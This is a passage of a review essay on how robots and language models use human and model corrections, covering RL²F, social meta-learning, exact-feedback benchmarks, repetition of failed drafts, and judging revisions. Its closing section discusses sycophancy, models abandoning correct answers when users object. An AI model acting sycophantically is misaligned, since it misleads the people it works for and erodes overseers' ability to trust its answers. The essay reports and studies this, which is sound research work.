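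Even if a supervisor is perfectly attentive, the fact that they don't intervene isn't enough to determine the right behaviour. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows that avoiding interventions only narrows down the possible policies, and tests the case where the supervisor has only an emergency stop. For instance, a robot that never moves would give the supervisor no reason to press it.

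In ARCHITECT's user test, the grasping tool was erratic, so a poor approach sometimes succeeded by luck. The participant then saw nothing to correct, and the system saved no skill for the next time the grasp failed. When the robot had to work with the box using only the skills saved from each participant's corrections, it failed for two of the three people who had given only one correction on the cup and succeeded for all three who had given two or more.

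## Training language models to use feedback

ARCHITECT worked because its language model could turn a remark about a pasta box into a working program. Language models don't always use feedback this well. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a user telling two leading models to "be concise" after each wrote a long explanation of a problem about pencils and erasers. One model shortened its explanation, while the other replied that it would keep its responses concise but left the explanation unchanged.

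Developers often deal with such failures by adding examples to the training data, while users often rewrite their prompts. Klissarov and colleagues argue that researchers can't keep up with every failure as tasks become more specific, and that users often already have the knowledge the model lacks. They therefore train models to use feedback, as Co-Reyes and colleagues did with a small simulated agent in 2018.

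### Hints from a teacher that has the answer

The method, Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback (RL²F), turns a problem with a checkable answer into a conversation between two models:

1. The student model attempts the problem.
2. A program checks the answer. If it is right, the student receives a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher model reads the attempt alongside private information, such as the reference solution or the results of hidden tests, and writes a hint.
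4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its input. If it runs out of turns, the reward is 0.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because it can see the solution and so doesn't need greater ability to give useful hints. It is instructed not to reveal the answer. Klissarov and colleagues used a text search and a second language model to check hints written by Gemini and GPT models, and these checks flagged a revealed solution in 0.3% of cases on average. The checks can still miss a hint that gives away part of an answer.

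RL²F has the two loops of meta-learning, but its inner loop involves no gradient steps. Finn and colleagues' inner loop changes the weights from θ to θ′, and their outer loop then has to work out how that change depended on the starting weights. In RL²F the inner loop is the conversation, and only the student's input changes:

First attempt: a₁ ~ π(· | problem; θ)

Second attempt: a₂ ~ π(· | problem, a₁, h₁; θ)

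Here π gives the probability of each possible reply, a₁ and a₂ are the attempts, and h₁ is the first hint. The weights θ are the same in both lines, so any improvement comes from what the model has read. After the conversation, the outer loop uses ordinary reinforcement learning to change θ so that successful conversations become more likely. This favours weights that let the model recover from a failed first attempt.

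### What training on mathematics changed

Klissarov and colleagues first applied the method to Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, using Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. They compared it with fine-tuning on written solutions and with single-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model gets one attempt per problem and no hints. All three improved the first attempt by about the same amount. Only the model trained with RL²F increased its lead over the original model as the conversation went on.

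They then trained a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a private set of harder mathematics problems. With hints, it nearly matched the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a collection of applied mathematics problems that students wrote for a graduate class. It also did better with a teacher on three kinds of problem outside its mathematics training. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

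| Task with a teacher | Original model | Single-turn training | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

Single-turn training on mathematics made almost no difference to performance on these tasks, even though the model had a teacher's hints. RL²F improved performance on all three, but two thirds of the total gain came from the language puzzles.

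Another ten tasks had no teacher. The model played a game, moved through a maze or questioned a user, and responded to what happened. The averages below are calculated from the ten rows. The paper's printed averages are about two points lower, but the gaps between columns are nearly the same.

| Task without a teacher | Original model | Single-turn training | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
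| Circuit decoding | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Eliciting user preferences | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Maze navigation | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Film recommendations | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Poker | 36.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Twenty questions | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Word chaining | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Wordle | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 53.5 |

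RL²F had the best score on seven of the ten tasks. It did worse than the original model at code editing and word chaining, and worse than single-turn training at circuit decoding. Word grouping, mazes and circuit decoding account for 40 of the roughly 48 points it gained over the original model in total. The average gain on the other seven tasks was about one point, which could be noise, since the table has no margins of error. The results support some transfer to tasks where a model has to revise its plans, but they are weak evidence for what Klissarov and colleagues call a fundamental ability that generalises far beyond mathematics. The loss in code editing matters because programmers often ask a model to revise code over several turns.

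### The same wrong answer three times

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the improvement to in-context plasticity, meaning how readily a model changes its predictions when its input contains new information. Their main example is a HardMath2 problem about how the solution to a differential equation behaves when z = x − t is very large. The accepted answer is 1 + 1/√z, which approaches 1, but the original and trained models both first answered −1/z, which approaches 0.

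The teacher told the original model that its mistake was probably assuming that the solution becomes small. The model wrote an argument against the hint and repeated −1/z. After a second hint, it gave the same answer without any reasoning. The trained model changed its answer after each of its two hints and was right on the third attempt.

However, the two models received different hints, because the teacher responds to each attempt. The trained model's reasoning suggests that its second hint pointed to solutions that approach 1, which is half the answer. The original model's second hint was to add a correction term to −1/z, to cancel a small leftover term in the equation. The question was only about the leading behaviour, which a smaller term would not have changed, so a model that followed this hint could still have been wrong. The first hint was sound, and the original model failed to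 use it, but the rest of the comparison partly reflects the trained model's better luck with the teacher's hints.

Models trained on single attempts often repeat their answers when given more attempts. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on single attempts at mathematics problems, then gave it five attempts at each problem. In about 70% of its failures, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. The researchers also compared existing models before and after such training. The share of different answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in one large model and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a small one.

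They explain this with the probability that two independent attempts give the same answer:

P(same answer) = Σ q(y)²

Here q(y) is the probability of answer y. Training on single attempts tends to concentrate this probability on fewer answers. If a model gives its most likely answer 50% of the time, two attempts both produce it 25% of the time, and this rises to 81% if the model gives that answer 90% of the time. A model that took full account of its failed attempts could avoid repeating them, but single-turn training never gives it failed attempts to learn from. This may be why such training improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's use of hints so little.

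### Learning to ask before answering

*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* tests a closely related method and shows in more detail how the training works and how the student's behaviour changes. Five of the same researchers worked on it, so it isn't an independent replication.

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems, with up to four turns per conversation. The student holds eight conversations about each problem, and the algorithm scores each one against the others:

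A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Suppose two of the eight conversations succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25, so A is about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training makes the replies in the successful conversations more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the student learns nothing from the problem. Hints can make some conversations succeed, which lets the student learn from problems it could almost never solve in one attempt. In practice, the reward for a success is also multiplied by 0.7 for each additional turn, which encourages the student to use hints promptly.

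Cook and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the student on saved conversations that had ended well, much as Liang and colleagues did with their robot users' chats, but reinforcement learning worked much better. Students trained on four-turn conversations kept improving for up to ten turns in tests. A stronger teacher gave more useful hints in tests, but using one during training made much less difference, so a student can learn to use feedback from a teacher no more capable than itself.

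The ability to use feedback transferred between mathematics and programming. After training on mathematics, the student did about as well as before on its first attempts at programming problems, but it solved more of the problems after feedback from a teacher with access to test results. Training on programming likewise improved its use of hints in mathematics.

Training on corrections also helped somewhat when a user gave a problem in pieces, with one more detail in each message. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

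| Problem | Original model | Single-turn reinforcement learning | Social meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all at once | 92.0 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| Mathematics, in pieces | 62.7 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| Programming, all at once | 76.3 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Programming, in pieces | 51.5 | 51.6 | 54.8 |

In mathematics, the original model lost 29 points when the problem arrived in pieces, and the trained one still lost 24. In programming, the gain was only about 3 points, with a margin of error of 2. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) attributes such losses to the model carrying reasoning from early turns into later ones, whether or not that reasoning still holds. It proposes training the model with rewards based on its own stronger performance when it gets the whole problem at once.

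When information is missing, a model can also ask for it. The student learned to do this only slowly when it was rewarded for right answers, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier fine-tuning stage called Q-priming. In the conversations for this stage, they replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with questions. The chance of a replacement was 0.75ᵗ on turn t, so it fell from 75% on the first turn to 42% on the third. To make the questions useful, they let the student model see the teacher's private information while writing them.

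After Q-priming and reinforcement learning, the student was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question when a problem came in pieces, and it made far fewer premature attempts. This habit helps an overseer because a question can reveal a misunderstanding before it causes an error that someone has to spot. But the test doesn't show how well people would answer these questions, because the simulated user sent the next piece of the problem whatever the student asked.

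### Using the hint, or just trying again

These tests count a problem as solved as soon as one attempt is right. More attempts can therefore only raise the score, and a student that simply varies its answers will benefit from them. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured how much of the improvement comes from retrying. They gave openly available models up to ten attempts at each problem and compared three conditions. In the first, the model saw its earlier attempts but got no feedback. In the second, it also received its own criticism, and in the third, criticism from whichever of thirteen models taught it best. The table shows the gain over the first attempt, in percentage points:

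| Problems | Retrying only | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced between 43% and 56% of the gain that models made with their best teacher. Choosing the best teacher for each student also overstates the benefit of feedback, since a typical teacher would have helped less. Still, good feedback added 10 to 17 points, so the students were using at least some of it. The first round of feedback helped most, and the attempt after it produced 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain over ten attempts.

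Cupiał and colleagues also support the claim that using feedback is a separate skill. They measured the share of initially failed problems that a student went on to solve:

Normalised gain = (accuracy after 10 attempts − accuracy at first attempt) / (1 − accuracy at first attempt)

A student that solves 40% of problems at first and 70% by the end has recovered half of its failures. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B on three of the four problem sets, but Gemma usually gained much more over the ten attempts and finished ahead. Across all student-teacher pairs, the choice of student affected the gain far more than the choice of teacher. This result, from a separate research group, suggests that a better corrector can't fully make up for a model that uses corrections badly. However, Cupiał and colleagues didn't test models trained with RL²F or social meta-learning.

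RL²F and social meta-learning still need to be compared with training over several turns in which models are told only that their answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues trained models this way, using messages such as "try again" and rewarding them for reaching the right answer. One version also penalised repeated answers. Success over several turns rose by up to 14% compared with single-turn training. Klissarov and colleagues compared RL²F with training that allowed only one attempt, and Cook and colleagues did the same for social meta-learning. Some of the benefit in these two studies could therefore come from learning not to repeat a failed answer, rather than from understanding the hint.

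Cook and colleagues have evidence that hints matter. After each hint, they measured the model's error on the correct answer, which falls as the model assigns that answer a higher probability. The error fell steadily over the conversation in a model trained on successful dialogues, while the original model showed no clear trend. However, ruling out the most likely wrong answer would also make every other answer more likely, including the correct one, so the fall in error doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. A direct test would be to give the same trained model useful hints on some problems and only "try again" on others.

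Klissarov and colleagues trained a student model both to use a teacher's hints and to predict them. The student then criticised its own attempts without seeing the solution, and did better than when a teacher with the solution gave the hints. In Cupiał and colleagues' tests, however, models without such training gained little from their own feedback. A model that can criticise itself may need less help, but its criticism reflects what it learned in training, which may not match what its user wants.

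### What is left after the conversation

Both methods train a lasting ability to use corrections, but corrections to the finished model still go only into its context, so they are lost when that context ends. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that turning such short-term adaptation into long-term knowledge remains unsolved.

Other researchers have tried to train the content of feedback into a model's weights. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains a single model as both a teacher that receives extra information and a student that must act without it. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses written criticism from a judge model in a similar way, so that the student no longer needs it after training.

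*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports that training a student model to imitate a teacher that sees hidden information can leave the student worse than the untrained model, because it copies steps that made sense only with that information. The paper instead proposes adding written instructions to the student's own practice attempts, only on tasks where it rarely succeeds, and then rewarding success as usual. This method had the best average score for all three students on both benchmarks.

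All of this happens during training. A remark in an ordinary chat changes the weights only if a developer collects it, decides that it is right and trains on it.

### The missing human teacher

As of October 2026, no test of RL²F or social meta-learning with human teachers appears to have been published. The teachers in both studies were language models, as were those in Cupiał and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues say that collecting real feedback from people over several turns is expensive and hard to organise. However, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* points out that users already routinely criticise models' outputs, so raw material for training exists. The closest evidence from people is Liang and colleagues' robot study, in which training on human conversations helped users turn more failed first attempts into successes.

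The teachers in RL²F had the solution or the test results, but people who ask a model for help and then correct it often don't know the answer. Cupiał and colleagues came closer to this situation by giving most of their teachers no private information, and the best of these teachers still helped. But a program had established that the student's answer was wrong before the teacher responded. People have to judge that for themselves, and they sometimes object to correct answers.

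RL²F training doesn't prepare a student for such objections, because a hint arrives only after a wrong answer. Changing the answer is therefore always reasonable, and the student never practises defending a correct one. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether this could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but leave the question to further studies. Their experiments measure success but not uptake or selectivity.

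People may also change their goals during a conversation. Someone planning a trip may ask for the cheapest hotel, then decide to pay more after seeing it. Cook and colleagues note that their experiments assume a fixed goal, as in a mathematics problem. This training therefore gives a model no practice at dropping a goal that was right two messages earlier.

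## Language models given complete and correct feedback

When a model fails after a hint, the hint may be at fault, as it may partly have been in Klissarov and colleagues' differential-equation example. *Feedback Friction* (June 2025) reduced this doubt by using targeted critiques written with access to the right answer, but models sometimes still gave wrong answers. The study ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but didn't find the mechanism. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly, and the paper suggests training models to use feedback instead. These results concern older models.

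A critique in words can be vague or leave something out. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this by using tasks that a program can check completely. After each draft, the program lists every remaining fault using the same fixed rules that decide whether the draft succeeds, so vague or incomplete feedback can't explain a model's failure.

### One length correction, step by step

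One family of tasks asks for a text with an exact number of words that also contains a few required words or phrases, usually four. The checker reports the current and target word counts, how many words to add or delete, and any required phrase that is missing. The model then rewrites its draft. Three quantities describe what happens:

Error: dₜ = W(yₜ) − N

Requested change: cₜ = −dₜ

Actual change: aₜ = W(yₜ₊₁) − W(yₜ)

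Here yₜ is the draft after t revisions, W is its word count and N is the target word count. The error after each revision is the previous error plus the actual change in word count, so the draft reaches the target only when the actual change equals the requested one.

Suppose the target is 120 words and the first draft has 134. With invented numbers, the loop might run like this:

| Revision | Words before | Error | Requested change | Actual change | New error |
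|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | +14 | −14 | −9 | +5 |
| 2 | 125 | +5 | −5 | −8 | −3 |
| 3 | 117 | −3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |

The first revision cuts too little, the second cuts too much, and the third cuts exactly the right amount. If the draft also contains all the required phrases, the loop ends successfully. Otherwise it continues for up to eight revisions.

### How 19 models did

Jiang and colleagues used two more families of tasks. Lexical tasks require the text to include certain words, put them in a certain position or end certain sentences with them. Compositional tasks fix the number of sentences and either forbid some words or limit the length of each sentence. Each family has 480 cases. Every lexical and compositional case has a human-written text that passes the check, and the length targets are the word counts of human-written answers, so impossible requests are unlikely to explain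 the failures.

Of the 19 models, 12 were open models that the researchers ran themselves, and seven ran on providers' servers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a selection of them met every requirement in one draft within eight revisions:

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
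| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1 | 54.8 | 97.1 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |
| All 19 models | 42.2 | 47.3 | 77.1 | 55.5 |

The average model failed nearly half the time, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 almost always succeeded.

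Even the two best models usually needed several corrections to reach an exact length. This is their cumulative success by number of revisions, with two smaller models for comparison:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 84.3 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 71.8 | 84.3 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 41.3 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
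| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

The first correction fixed about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed drafts and 38% of Claude Opus 5's, even though it specified exactly how many words to add or delete. The near-perfect final scores depend on a checker that recounts the words after every draft. A person who asked once for a shorter text and didn't check the result would often get the wrong length.

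These tasks also test skills other than using feedback. A model could interpret "delete 14 words" correctly and then miscount. The scores don't distinguish miscounting from misinterpreting the feedback, and a tool for counting words would fix only the miscounting.

### The same draft, different results

Each model wrote its own first draft, so some models might have started closer to the target. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave several models identical first drafts for 240 of the length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama did better with the other models' drafts, succeeding on 81% to 85% of them, while those models succeeded on 8% to 25% of their own. The difference in success rates therefore comes from how the models revise.

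A further experiment kept the draft fixed and changed only the target, to see how each model responded to requests of different sizes. Imagine a model that always makes a fixed fraction k of the requested change:

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) dₜ

A model with k = 1 corrects the error in one revision. With k = 0.5 each revision halves the error, with k = 0 the error stays the same, and with k above 2 each revision makes it larger. Real models were less regular, but each had a pattern that recurred on new texts. Qwen3 32B could cut too many words when asked to delete and add too few when asked to add. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for every request tested between cutting 10 words and adding 20.

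Gemma 2 9B's typical change was close to the requested one in both directions, but the model completed only 29.6% of the length tasks. These tasks allow no error, and a model whose changes are right on average can still miss by a word or two on most attempts.

Model size explains little of this when the models come from different families. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher mean than the 70B version, and it beat Qwen3 32B, a model four times its size, by 20 points. Size does seem to help when models are otherwise similar. Among the standard Qwen3 models, the mean rose with every step in size, from 17.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 56.0% at 32 billion.

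Instruction training also matters. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, barely reacted to a range of requests to delete words. Instruction training largely fixed this in Llama. In Qwen, it reduced the edits that made the error larger but increased those that left the word count unchanged. This fits the previous section's finding that training can improve the use of feedback, though the training here had broader aims.

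### Repeating an earlier draft

In most failed runs, the model eventually repeated an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 84.8% of failed runs on length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks. In roughly half to two thirds of all failed runs, the last three drafts were identical.

Repetition predicted failure later in the run. For length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the odds of later success for a run consisting entirely of repeats were about 5% of the odds for a run without any, after adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other differences. Extra rounds rarely helped. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, and 10 of those were by Llama 3.1 8B.

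They also tested whether the old conversation makes a model keep repeating itself. In runs where the model had begun to repeat itself, they deleted everything except the task, the latest draft and the latest report, then let the model continue. The chance of a new draft on the next attempt rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 21.7% and 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made repetition more likely.

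Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, offers an explanation that applies to very small models. Software agents act by writing calls to tools, such as a command that looks up a contact. When a call fails, the system normally adds both the call and the error message to the agent's context. Gumaan tested the effect of this on six models from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM2 families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

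To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

total change = effect of seeing the call + added effect of the error message

The first part accounted for 83% of the total. The models tended to copy whatever call was in their context, and the error message did little to prevent this.

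However, Gumaan made the failed calls by altering correct ones, so that every model faced the same items, and no model would have written any of them as its first choice. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a wrong call in the context biases a small model toward repeating it, but not how often agents repeat their own errors. After the failure, the three SmolLM2 models would have copied the call exactly in 27% to 43% of cases, while two of the other three models never would have. The effect weakened with model size, but Gumaan declines to predict the size at which it would disappear, because the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion parameters depending on which single model is left out.

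Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the situation that had led to the mistake.

Some larger models resubmit failed work unchanged too. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On programming problems, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, the failed test showed the function name that the code had to define. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen submitted the same code three times, then noted on the fourth attempt that the names didn't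 match but kept the old name.

### Fixing one requirement and breaking another

A revision can also follow the feedback and still fail. One of Yen and colleagues' tasks was to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 numbered requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did the task and also wrote its own feedback, with access to the grading criteria. These are the requirements it failed on each attempt:

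| Attempt | Requirements failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 |
| 3 | 4, 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |

Requirement 4 was to flag damaging generalisations about groups, and requirement 11 was not to rewrite content with serious ethical problems. The last revision fixed the failure on requirement 4 by proposing rewrites, which broke requirement 11. Claude Opus 4.7 also broke requirements that it had met before, but it passed on its fourth attempt.

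Yen and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Max, on seven benchmarks. They had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It classified 44% as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. Many of the revisions in the first group still failed the task, mostly when the task had many requirements to meet at once. These labels come from a language model, although a second model put 80% of a sample in the same category.

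A small risk of breaking each requirement adds up. In the set of tasks that includes the podcast, a model's best later attempt broke about 2% of the requirements it had met at first. If 17 requirements were already met and each had an independent 2% chance of breaking, at least one would break 29% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁷). A person who checks only whether the model fixed what they complained about would miss the newly broken requirement.

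### Editing the fault in place

Ordinary feedback leaves the faulty text in the context and adds a correction after it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested a different procedure:

1. The user finds the faulty passage in the model's reply and corrects it there.
2. The user deletes the later text that depends on it.
3. The model continues writing from the corrected passage.

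They tried this on five open models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. On most of the tasks GPT-5-mini took the user's place. It wrote a critique with access to the right answer, and for the new procedure it also made the edit. An intermediate version used the same kind of edit but sent the edited reply as a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in the context. The figures are percentages of problems solved within nine revisions:

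| Model and problems | Ordinary feedback | Edit sent as a message | Edit in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, science | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

Most of the gain on the science questions came from the edit itself, while on the mathematics problems more of it came from continuing directly from the corrected text. Some of the benefit may be GPT-5-mini's work, since it wrote the corrected passage rather than the smaller model. But its edits were often poor, with only 40.6% appropriate when it corrected Gemma 3 4B on mathematics, so a careful person might achieve more.

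Choi and colleagues also measured uptake directly, which few of these studies do. They used logic puzzles in which the feedback named some of the wrong cells in a grid and gave their correct values. In ordinary conversations, the models corrected a smaller share of the named cells as the conversation went on. They kept over 90% of the cells that were already right, but by the end they fixed fewer than one in ten of the wrong cells the feedback hadn't mentioned. Editing in place gave higher uptake in the later turns and fixed more of the unmentioned errors throughout.

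Fifteen people then used both methods to improve summaries that Gemma 3 27B had written of scientific papers they knew well. They rated editing in place above ordinary feedback on all five questions, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. They gave the highest ratings to a version that let them use either method. Some found ordinary feedback better when they knew roughly what change they wanted but not the exact wording.

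Editing in place is therefore more work for the person, who has to supply the right text rather than only notice a mistake. It also requires a system that lets a model continue from an edited reply, which most commercial providers don't offer. Choi and colleagues tested no closed models for this reason, so their results don't show whether the method would help a model that already follows most corrections.

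### From "this is the fix" to "wrong"

People often can't supply the right text, or don't take the time. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much is lost when feedback is less specific. They took answers to difficult user questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model plant one fault in each. For example, a database command that deleted inactive users became one that deleted all users. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of help:

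| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% fixed | 49.2% fixed |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model gained more percentage points, but it also had more faults left to fix. With full instructions, both models fixed about two thirds of the faults they had missed without feedback. When told only what the problem was, Gemini fixed 47% and Qwen 33%. When told only that there was a problem, they fixed 25% and 20%, less than half as many as with an explanation of the fix. A language model judged whether each fault was gone, and it agreed well with human annotators on these planted faults.

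Telling a model only that its answer is wrong also helps more when the model can find the fault by itself. Yen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five independent attempts at a set of programming problems, and it solved 35.8%. When it saw its earlier attempts and a message that they had failed, it solved 61.7%, and with details of the failed tests it solved 97.5%. Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 32.5% with or without the failure message, and 45.8% with the details.

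On the tasks that include the podcast review, the model can't work out the grading criteria just by thinking harder. Yen and colleagues counted how many of the requirements missed on the first attempt five models had met by their best later attempt:

| Help after each failure | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| None, independent attempts | 36.5% |
| Told only that the attempt failed | 34.4% |
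| Critique written without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Critique written with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

A critique by someone who didn't know the grading criteria was no more useful than starting again. Feedback helped by supplying information about what the grader wanted, so people with particular standards have to state them, even to a capable model.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

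The strongest models can almost always act on complete and correct feedback about a short, checkable text if they get several rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached at least 98.8% in every family of Jiang and colleagues' tasks. Most of the other models tested did not reach this level. Because every correction was right, the results also can't show whether a model would follow only correct feedback.

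Open-ended tasks are much less settled. Yen and colleagues' results for two models show how much success varies with the task, even when the same model is revising. The first figure in each pair is the percentage solved in five independent attempts, and the second is the percentage solved in up to five attempts with feedback:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 63 → 100 | 55 → 93 |
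| Answering health questions | 3 → 63 | 8 → 80 |
| Applying specialist knowledge supplied in the prompt | 7 → 50 | 13 → 30 |
| Writing research reports | 3 → 27 | 0 → 10 |

Feedback helped a great deal on every kind of task, but both models still failed most of the research reports. There were only about 30 tasks of each kind, and the second figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever type of detailed feedback worked best for each model. Both models are older than the two that did best in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Newer models may do better, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

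They also can't show why research reports are harder to correct. The reports may require more skill, the feedback may be less complete, or the grader may be inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues could rule out the last two explanations only because a program can count words and match phrases without error.

Even measuring whether a correction worked is hard on such tasks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at planted faults that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed with feedback but not without it. They showed both versions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked which was better. It chose the version with the fault removed only 54.6% of the time, and otherwise preferred the faulty one or called a tie. With feedback from real conversations, it chose the version that addressed the user's complaint only 34% of the time. The 34% figure is less certain because the automatic labels for which version addressed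 the complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators. The judge tended to favour improvements in style, while feedback led to more changes in content. A developer who uses such a judge to choose between revisions could therefore discard the one that did what the user asked.

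## Language models given wrong corrections

When a model follows a user's mistaken correction, it gives up a right answer because the user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy. They also use the word for flattery and general over-agreement, but only the first sense matters for correction.

A model could avoid sycophancy completely by never changing an answer, but then nobody could correct it. A useful test therefore has to measure how often the model accepts correct objections as well as how often it accepts wrong ones.

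### Why uptake is a poor measure

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its overseer objects to 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, that makes 7 right objections and 9 wrong ones. Most of the objections are mistaken, even though the overseer is fairly good at spotting errors, because there are nine times as many right answers to object to. If accepting an objection always fixes a wrong answer and always spoils a right one, the results look like this:

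| What the model accepts | Uptake of all objections | Selectivity | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 points | 90% |
| Everything | 100% | 0 points | 88% |
| Half of the right objections and half of the wrong ones | 50% | 0 points | 89% |
| 90% of the right objections and 20% of the wrong ones | 51% | 70 points | 94.5% |

A model that accepts every objection ends up less accurate than if nobody had corrected it. Two of the models accept about half of all objections, but their final accuracy differs by 5.5 points, so the acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to whether corrections help.

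The general formula is:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) h c − a f k

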